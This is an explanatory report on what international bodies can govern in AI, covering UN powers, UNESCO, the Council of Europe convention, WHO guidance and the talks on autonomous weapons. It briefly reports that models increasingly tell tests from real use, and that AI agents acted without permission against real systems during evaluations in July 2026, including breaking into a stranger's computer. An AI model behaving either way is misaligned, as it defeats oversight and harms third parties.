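# What international bodies can govern in AI: uses of the technology and the development of frontier models

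## What are the stages of AI, and what powers can an international body have over them?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the treaties, recommendations, technical standards and standing forums through which states try to agree on how people should build and use AI systems. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, put the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 as of November 2025. Very little international governance creates legal duties. The law scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, calls it "overwhelmingly non-binding" and adds that a few private companies decide what the most advanced AI will be, how fast it arrives and what safeguards it has.

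Whether international bodies could do more depends on when in a model's life someone wants to intervene and what kind of power the body has at that stage.

### From chips to incidents

Much of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability then available. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from drafting text to writing software, whereas older systems did one. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the process of making such a model into six technical steps, from collecting data to monitoring after deployment. A slightly different division suits governance better because it follows the points where an authority could intervene: the supply of chips, training, evaluation, use inside the company, release, downstream use, and the response to incidents.

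A developer needs chips first because pre-training, the initial part of training and the one that uses the most computing power, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer refines the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers, usually testing it between rounds.

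Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. Lawmakers use it to set thresholds because they can quantify it. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, which 100,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would cross in about 29 days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Based on estimated compute, that threshold excludes France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. A fixed threshold becomes less useful over time because developers need less compute to achieve the same results. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level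 of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Developers also now get large gains from extra computation when a model is used, which a count of training operations leaves out.

In evaluation, the developer or an outsider tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

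A company can use a model internally long before releasing it to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used this way. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that this stage deserves separate attention because internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and may have permissions that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or starting training runs. Outsiders learn about internal use mainly from the company. In what follows, "development" covers training, evaluation, internal use and the decision to release.

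At release, the developer can keep the model's weights and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes open-weight releases as "one-directional". A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

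Downstream use is what people, firms and governments do with the model or with products built on it. Incident response is reporting a failure, tracing its cause and fixing or withdrawing the system. This stage is listed last, but an incident can happen before release, as the July 2026 events show.

### Six things an international body can do

| Function | What the body does | Example outside AI |
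|---|---|---|
| Inform | Assesses the evidence and publishes its findings | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Convene | Brings governments and others together to talk | The annual UN climate conferences |
| Agree principles | Records shared aims, often without legal duties | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 |
| Set technical standards | Specifies how to build, test or operate something | The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for aircraft |
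| Verify | Checks that a state or company does what it promised | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Compel | Orders states to act, with penalties behind the order | The Security Council's trade embargo on Iraq in 1990 |

Scholars list the possible functions of an international body differently. Ho and colleagues count eight, including building frontier AI jointly and sharing access to it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) uses five processes: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance, and giving states and companies reasons to comply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that nuclear models feature prominently in proposals for monitoring and verification.

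The six functions require very different things of states. A government can host a conference or receive a scientific report without changing anything at home. For verification, it must let outsiders see data centres, records or test results that it or its companies may want to keep secret. Verification also requires a prior agreement precise enough for an inspector to check against. An international body's success at informing and convening is therefore little evidence that it could verify or compel.

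### Where the legal power comes from

An international body has the powers that states gave it in its founding text, which for the UN is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Articles 10 to 14, the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, may discuss almost any question within the Charter's scope, start studies and make recommendations, which members have no duty to follow. The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself, since it approves the budget and can set up subsidiary organs. In August 2025 it created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither placed a duty on any developer. Camelli and de Mooij note that the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate and received no new money from the regular budget.

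Article 2(7) adds that the Charter does not authorise the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A government could plausibly argue that licensing its own AI companies is such a matter. The article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which the Security Council decides on.

The Security Council is the only UN organ that can order states in general to do something. Members agree in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then require measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications (Article 41), and if those are inadequate, it may use force (Article 42). This wording allows the Council to find that an AI project threatens the peace,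 but such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and both states hold a veto. The Council has debated AI, but it cannot bind either government unless that government consents or abstains.

Specialised agencies such as UNESCO (education, science and culture), the International Telecommunication Union and the civil aviation agency were each set up by their own treaty, and under Article 58 the UN only makes recommendations to coordinate their work. The Assembly therefore could not give the aviation agency control over model training by passing a resolution. Article 59 lets the UN initiate negotiations for a new agency, but states would still have to agree to its treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a UN-centred system with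 some oversight authority, but even this ambitious proposal would have member states' duties develop gradually through instruments such as conventions.

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and those states then bind companies through their own law. This can leave a gap between agreeing a treaty and binding companies, as with the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, its obligations are principles for states to put into domestic law, and each party can choose how to treat the private sector. It was not yet binding as of March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The European Union is the main exception. Its member states have given it power by treaty to pass regulations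 that apply directly to companies, such as the EU AI Act.

Most other texts are non-binding declarations, recommendations or resolutions, which states endorse without a legal duty to follow them. They can still have effects because governments copy from them. For example, the G20's AI text follows principles already adopted by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. This created no direct legal obligation for the states or companies concerned.

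International arrangements also differ in how many states they involve. A multilateral body, such as the UN, has many members and is usually open to a whole region or the world. A small-group agreement is limited to chosen states, such as the G7 industrial democracies. A bilateral agreement has two parties. Any of these can be binding or non-binding; the India–US technology initiative TRUST, for instance, is a dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij, who argue for the UN, concede that small groups can move faster on technical standards, but such groups leave out most of the world. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states were party to none.

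### One model, three countries

Suppose a company trains a frontier model in country A and sells access through a cloud provider in country B, and a hospital in country C uses the resulting product to help doctors read scans.

If A imports its chips, the first decision may lie with the exporting governments rather than with any of the three, because exporters can refuse to sell. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports to China of AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are national, even where governments coordinate them.

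Once the chips are in place, a company trains and evaluates the model on A's territory. A can license, inspect and fine that company, while B and C have no comparable power over it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions in C's position, including the EU, and none outside the EU imposed a binding evaluation requirement on model developers. Several had set up bodies to observe models, but almost all of these lacked the power to act on what they found. If A has no rule on testing, C is unlikely to impose one.

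The company's staff start using the model before B or C has heard of it, and even A may see little at this stage. Kwon and Casper compare the 2025 rules and find that California's law and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use and call for quarterly summaries. But neither law defines its trigger word, "extensively", or provides an independent check. The EU Act appears to cover systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those used only for scientific research. It is hard for a regulator outside the company to tell where research ends and ordinary business begins.

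B first gains real leverage at release, when it can set conditions for selling the model in its market. Scholars disagree about how far those conditions influence development. Some of those reviewed by Schwab and colleagues expect a developer to keep one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Others think EU safety measures will become the global baseline, because they apply to the model itself and separate versions cost too much. If the company publishes the weights instead, the hospital can download them without a sale to which B could attach conditions.

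C has ample authority over the hospital's use of the system. It can apply its rules on medical devices, patient data and public purchasing, and it can tell the hospital to stop using the system. Existing law is also most extensive at this stage. Across the twenty jurisdictions, duties mostly fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, and prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities.

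Then the product misreads a series of scans. The hospital reports the errors to C's health regulator, which can suspend the product but may have no way to obtain training records from A. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, and New York within 72 hours, but those rules target catastrophic harms and probably don't cover diagnostic errors in a foreign hospital. The developer can correct a closed model for every customer at once, but if the weights are open, it can only publish a fix, which the hospital may not install.

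An international body could have helped at several points, for example by giving C's regulator good evidence or supplying a common standard for tests in A. To order the company to test, delay or withdraw the model, it would have needed a treaty and a government to enforce it. In 2023, Ho and colleagues listed existing international efforts for only three of their eight functions: building consensus, setting standards, and controlling inputs through export restrictions. They listed none for monitoring compliance. States have added institutions since then, so we need to reassess which of the six functions now exist internationally, and at which stages between the chip and the hospital.

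## What have international bodies agreed about AI ethics and civilian uses?

International agreements on civilian AI consist mostly of principles. The OECD's 2019 recommendation was the first intergovernmental text on the subject, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, but only the OECD's 38 members and eight other states adhere to it. UNESCO adopted a near-universal text in 2021, as did the UN General Assembly in 2024, and the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty for signature in 2024. Most of these texts mention the design, development and testing of AI as well as its use, but the follow-up they provide for almost always concerns what governments do about AI in their own countries.

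### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Paris on 23 November 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* puts the number of supporting states at 193, while *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, puts it at 194. The counts differ because the United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021 and rejoined in 2023. A UNESCO recommendation commits states politically but, unlike a UNESCO convention, does not bind them legally.

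The Recommendation covers the whole life of an AI system, from research and design through use to dismantling. It sets out ten principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and then lists what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including education, health and work. Some of this is fairly specific and leaves governments less room for interpretation than the OECD and G20 texts do. For example, states should support women and girls as entrepreneurs and involve them at every stage of AI development, as *The Gender Code* (2025) describes.

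The firmest language concerns uses of AI. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes the recommendation's statement that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The member states also agreed that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that AI should not have legal personality, so that a person or company is always responsible for the harm an AI system causes.

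On development, the Recommendation asks developers to test a system widely before putting it on the market if it may threaten human rights. Read literally, this would cover many frontier models. But UNESCO has no way to find out which models a company is training, and its members did not give it the authority to ask.

UNESCO itself has followed up with two tools and a request that states report regularly on what they have done. The Readiness Assessment Methodology covers a country's laws, institutions, skills, research and infrastructure. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes this methodology as a diagnostic process rather than a fixed scale for comparing countries' policies. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single AI system, and UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who are about to buy one. A government that completes both will know whether it has a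 competent regulator and whether a particular purchase is wise, but it will still know very little about a model that a foreign company has not yet released.

The United States is leaving UNESCO again. It gave notice on 22 July 2025, and the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*, so it was still a member in early December 2026. Euronews, in the Arabic-language *Israel welcomes the step* (2025), reported that the United States provided about 8% of UNESCO's budget and that the financial damage would probably be limited. It also reported that the Biden administration had rejoined partly to counter the influence of China, by then the largest contributor. The exit doesn't change the Recommendation's legal force, because it was never binding, but the government with jurisdiction over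 many of the leading developers will have no vote when members revise the text.

### The General Assembly's texts of 2024

The United States and China each brought a resolution on civilian AI to the UN General Assembly in 2024. The American one became resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). UN General Assembly records show that it passed without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

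Resolution 78/265 applies only to the non-military domain, but on its face it covers the development of AI systems as much as their use. The Assembly listed eleven stages in the life cycle of an AI system, beginning with "pre-design" and including development, evaluation and testing. Paragraph 6(b) covers measures to identify and reduce risks "during the design and development and prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems. Paragraph 6(c) covers ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and paragraph 6(h) covers international standards for training and testing.

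The resolution uses much weaker verbs for development than for use, however. In paragraph 5, the Assembly "calls upon" states to stop or refrain from using AI systems that nobody can operate in line with human rights law or that put those rights at undue risk. On testing before release, it "encourages" states, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, to promote safe AI by "encouraging effective measures". A government could let its developers decide what to test and still claim to be acting consistently with the resolution. No paragraph obliges states to report what they have done, even about uses.

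The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted China's resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). Capacity-building means giving developing countries the skills, infrastructure and access they need to use and build AI. The resolution contains almost the same list of life-cycle stages and also leaves out military AI. Where its operative paragraphs mention development, they aim to help more countries take part in it, for example through technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and joint research laboratories. The resolution does not ask anyone to evaluate a model before release.

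China also secured a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. A government subject to chip export controls could cite that phrase to oppose the controls, although the resolution does not mention chips. The American resolution also contains nearly the same words, in a more weakly worded paragraph. The only concrete follow-up was a request for the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face.

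In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that also covers only the non-military domain. Its AI objective commits states to assess where the technology is heading, make their national rules more compatible, build capacity and promote human oversight. States also agreed in the Compact to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Compact went further than resolution 78/265 towards standing institutions but gave less detail about models, and none of its AI commitments deals with testing before release. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". That description could also reasonably apply to resolution 78/265, which had been adopted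 six months earlier without objection from any member state.

### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike all of these texts, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where people build or use AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, adopted it on 17 May 2024 (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Eleven non-member states, including the United States, took part in the two years of negotiations, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. States from any region can become parties.

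A party must make sure that people can challenge AI decisions which significantly affect their rights, that users have the information they need to do so, and that someone assesses and reduces the risks. Article 16 also requires parties to consider whether to ban particular uses, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". These duties can affect how a company builds a system. How far they do so depends on Article 3, which defines the convention's scope in four steps:

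- **Public and private actors.** Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", and it chooses how. It can apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which.
- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law.
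- **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.

The clause on research and development matters most for frontier models. Suppose country A, where the company in the earlier example trains its model, became a party to the convention. While the model is in training and nobody has access to it, the convention would not normally apply. Once customers can buy it, A would have to address the risks. It is unclear whether the convention would cover internal use, because Article 3 does not settle whether a model that only the company's staff can use has been "made available". The exception for testing could also cover more than it appears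 to. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during an evaluation, as agents did in the tests that came to light in July 2026, a court could plausibly find that the test interfered with that person's privacy. No court has had to decide either question.

The declarations made so far under the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed in the Dutch government's treaty database, show how much freedom its clause on private actors leaves. Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors without further qualification. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify them. The EU will use its existing AI Act to apply the chapters to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. The EU did not name training among these activities, though the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

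As of 23 October 2026, the same database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified. The EU had ratified on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The European Parliament had earlier consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

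The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. None of the EU's own members has signed separately, so unless new states sign, the three must come from fifteen signatories that include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. It had only one ratification in late October, so it could not have been in force in early December 2026.

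Even in force, the convention would rely on governments to police themselves. Each party must set up or designate a domestic oversight body and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot inspect a company or fine a state. Unlike UNESCO's text, though, the convention would make it a breach of international law for a party to do nothing, and in some countries people could rely on the treaty in court.

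### How the World Health Organization handles AI in health

A specialised agency already has member states, an area of responsibility and contacts in the relevant ministries, so it can start work on AI without a new treaty. The World Health Organization (WHO) has done this for medicine, and its advice applies to the hospital in country C whose software reads scans.

WHO's constitution lets its member states adopt regulations on a short list of health subjects and vote for recommendations. The regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time. For AI, WHO chose a less formal option than either and published expert guidance. It appointed a panel that consulted for two years, and in June 2021 it issued *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, which contains six principles on matters such as patient autonomy, safety and accountability. In January 2024 it added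 guidance on large multi-modal models, general-purpose models that can handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. That guidance has more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and healthcare providers.

C's government could use them roughly as a checklist. It should assign a regulator to assess and approve models and applications meant for healthcare. After release, independent auditors should examine any model in large-scale use and publish their results, broken down by patients' age, race or disability. If C follows this advice, the scan-reading product will need approval before the hospital buys it. If an audit then showed that the product misses more tumours in older patients, the regulator could suspend it or require changes.

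C supplies all the legal power here. WHO offers expertise that a small ministry may lack and a template that many countries can share. The template also gives WHO some influence over developers, because a company that wants to sell medical products in forty countries would rather prepare for one set of questions.

WHO also addresses developers directly, for example by asking them to involve patients and clinicians from the early stages of design. It cannot inspect them, and the company in A can ignore the request unless a regulator makes it a condition of approval. Whether a product needs approval usually depends on what the company sells it for. If doctors ask an ordinary chatbot about their patients, and its developer never marketed it as a medical device, the health regulator may have nothing to approve. So even a well-organised agency has more control over AI sold for its sector than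 over a general-purpose model that people use there.

### Training, advice and money for developing countries

Guidance of this kind is of little use to a government without staff who can apply it, and much of the UN's practical work on AI is meant to address that shortage. UNESCO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) both assess countries. In January 2026, 77 countries were using UNESCO's tools, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Develops National AI Strategy Guided by UNESCO Ethics Framework* (2026). UNDP runs a separate series of assessments at governments' request. It had completed 26 by July 2026, with ten more under way, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

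Assessments cost little compared with the measures they tend to recommend. In 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by Guterres, proposed a network of centres that would offer training, computing power and data, and a global fund to help pay for these. States were cautious about funding in the Global Digital Compact, asking the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". The UN's *Objective 5.9* gives this task to its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

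Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a fund that would bring countries up to a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, and help each write a national AI strategy. The Secretary-General's report suggested an initial target of $1–3 billion. A first set of countries would move up one tier on the report's scale of AI capacity within two to four years. Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding, development banks would be partners, and companies might also contribute.

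In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Guterres called for $3 billion, the top of that range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In his speech, published by the UN, he said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. India alone had secured $90 billion in investment commitments by the time of the summit, thirty times what Guterres wanted for the whole developing world. He also welcomed member states' response to his call for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, so the network had some government support by then, while the fund was still an appeal for money.

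A fund of this size could help the regulator in country C considerably, since it might use the money to train examiners or hire people who can read a technical audit. The fund would not give that country any say over how the company in country A trains its next model. More computing power in more countries might even mean that development needs oversight in more places, although $3 billion spread across dozens of states would not pay for many frontier training runs.

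### Have these texts changed anything?

Critics can object that most of these instruments are only words, and for some of the strongest provisions that objection is hard to answer. The EU now bans certain forms of social scoring, as UNESCO's Recommendation urges, but the European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation. China joined in adopting the Recommendation's sentence against mass surveillance but has kept its very large networks of facial recognition cameras, and UNESCO has no power under the Recommendation to penalise it. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention, the only one so far, did not require much change either, because the EU plans to carry out its duties through an act it had passed two years earlier.

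The evidence is better from countries that were writing their first AI policies or revising recent ones. Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment and publish the result, according to Índice Latam, and the process took less than a year. UNESCO and a Chilean consultancy sought views from more than 300 experts, campaigners and members of the public, and recommended ways to update the national AI policy. In May 2024 the government presented an updated policy and sent Congress an AI bill. The bill sorts systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO was probably one influence among several.

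India's case is more recent and less certain. Its assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 experts, according to Hindustan Times' *UNESCO report urges India to review AI risks, environmental impact*. The report, published in February 2026, recommended reviewing gaps in the law and asked India's AI Safety Institute to map risks across sectors and consider a public record of AI incidents. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, called it a "report card" and said the government could still adjust its AI programme. India had already tightened its rules on unlawful online material and on labelling AI-generated content, so those changes cannot be attributed to UNESCO's report.

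Other governments have so far promised to use the texts. Laos announced in January 2026 that its coming AI strategy would follow the findings of its assessment. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Latin American and Caribbean states aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in the Santiago Declaration. It is hard to say how far governments will act on these promises. ITU judged in 2025 that implementation of the Recommendation was still at an early stage and that governments could interpret terms such as "fairness" differently. The readiness assessment has no fixed scale, so it cannot easily show whether a country has improved or done better than a similar country that never took part.

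The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. A ministry with few staff can save years by starting from a text its government has already endorsed, and officials can use that endorsement to argue for a budget or a bill. But the changes in Chile, India and Laos concern how a state plans for AI and governs its use at home. None of them involved a frontier developer changing how it trains, tests or releases a model.

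## Why have military uses been hard to govern?

Most agreements on civilian AI leave out defence. Military AI is therefore a good test of the idea that international bodies can govern uses more easily than development. A weapon that picks its own targets is plainly a use of the technology, the danger to civilians is easy to explain, and states have held expert talks about such weapons since 2014. As of early December 2026, they had not agreed on any binding rules written for them.

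### The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. The operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot decides whether to fire. AI lets a weapon recognise more kinds of target, but it can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

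The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. So the group could write down what a treaty might contain, but it had no authority to negotiate one.

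Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. The rule also affects drafting long before anyone formally objects, because delegations that want strong language know they will need the agreement of states that oppose it.

### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

The group settled on a two-part approach, set out in its working draft as it stood in December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. This includes any weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. States would also refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, apart from a few kept for training and countermeasures.

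The second part would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Each would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the drafters broke down into practical measures. If an army sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles, for example, its commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and be able to switch the drone off in time. The drone's software should not be able to change the mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning in flight. Before deployment, the state should test the drone in realistic conditions and review whether it is lawful.

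Much of this concerns development, and the draft required states to take its rules into account in "design, development, and use". The group dropped that wording at its last session, which ended in early September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one day of that session, records the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleting the paragraph on manufacturing. He explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations, which Austria and Brazil accepted with regret.

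The adopted report does not mention design or development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Some duties that apply before a weapon is used remained, including legal reviews of new weapons, but each state carries out its own reviews.

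According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the report was adopted that the text creates no new legal obligations, should not become the basis for a treaty, and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A body checking how a weapon's software works would probably need to see at least the code or the data.

### Does existing law suffice?

Nobody in the talks disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Russia sees no convincing argument for adding to these rules. Its delegate also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war and said each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference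 of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United States asked for more time to work out how the existing rules apply, and India did not want a framework that would impede legitimate research or stigmatise the technology.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty with firmer limits. The ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It is unlawful to attack a soldier who is trying to surrender, but a weapon that recognises uniforms and rifles may not detect that he is surrendering. Opponents of a treaty can reply that using the weapon in that situation would already be illegal, and that a general ban would also rule out lawful attacks, for example on a position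 where no one is wounded or surrendering.

That reply is correct about the law, but it leaves each government to judge its own weapons, usually in secret. Two armies could apply the same principle of distinction to the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have to explain its reasoning. Austria made roughly this point in September when it warned against many national interpretations of the same law. A treaty would help most by giving every government the same specific rule, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on people.

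Compliance with a treaty would still be hard to check. Whether a drone waits for a human to approve a strike can depend on a software setting, so a banned drone could look identical to a permitted one when inspected. This weakens the case for a treaty somewhat, but states have often agreed to rules of war without being able to check compliance in advance, and a clear ban would make it easier to say afterwards that a state had broken the rules.

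### What happened in Geneva in November 2026

The parties met for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that states at least start negotiations, but the proposal failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

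Russia held up the formal sessions for much of the week by objecting to observers, including the EU, so delegations had to work informally. In the early hours of 21 November they agreed on "the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years. Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) reports that they chose "elaboration" because some countries had rejected "negotiation". The expert group is to report to a meeting of the parties in 2028.

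The outcome is slightly more than an extension. The old group could only formulate elements, while the new one can develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. But the mandate does not commit any state to one, and the parties will again decide by consensus in 2028.

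Russia was the most visible obstacle to binding rules, but two EU diplomats told reporters that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also resisted them. A Brazilian diplomat said that "some people are hiding behind Russia."

The consensus rule doesn't fully explain the result either. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (at least 65) can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch reported 70 by September. Panama suggested exploring Article 8, but the majority has so far not used it.

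It has good reason to hesitate, because a conference could write a protocol but could not make Russia or the United States join. In 1997, states dissatisfied with the convention's rules on landmines negotiated a full ban elsewhere, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The ban still changed how many armies behaved, so a treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states would have some value. But the states most likely to stay out include several that are developing these weapons. Even South Africa, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, warned against moving the talks out of the convention.

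### Votes in the General Assembly and the REAIM declarations

In the General Assembly no state can block a resolution alone, so the votes there show how isolated the opponents are.

| Text | Date | For | Against | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241, autonomous weapons | December 2023 | 152 | 4 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Resolution 79/62, autonomous weapons | December 2024 | 166 | 3 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
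| Resolution 79/239, military AI | December 2024 | 159 | 2 | North Korea, Russia |
| Resolution 80/57, autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee draft, autonomous weapons | October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text went further and called for negotiations on rules (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The vote on that text took place in the First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament before the Assembly votes. Support for the resolutions barely changed over these years, but the United States, which had voted for them in 2023 and 2024,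 began voting against them in 2025. This change by a large military power mattered more to the convention's talks in Geneva than 163 votes in New York did.

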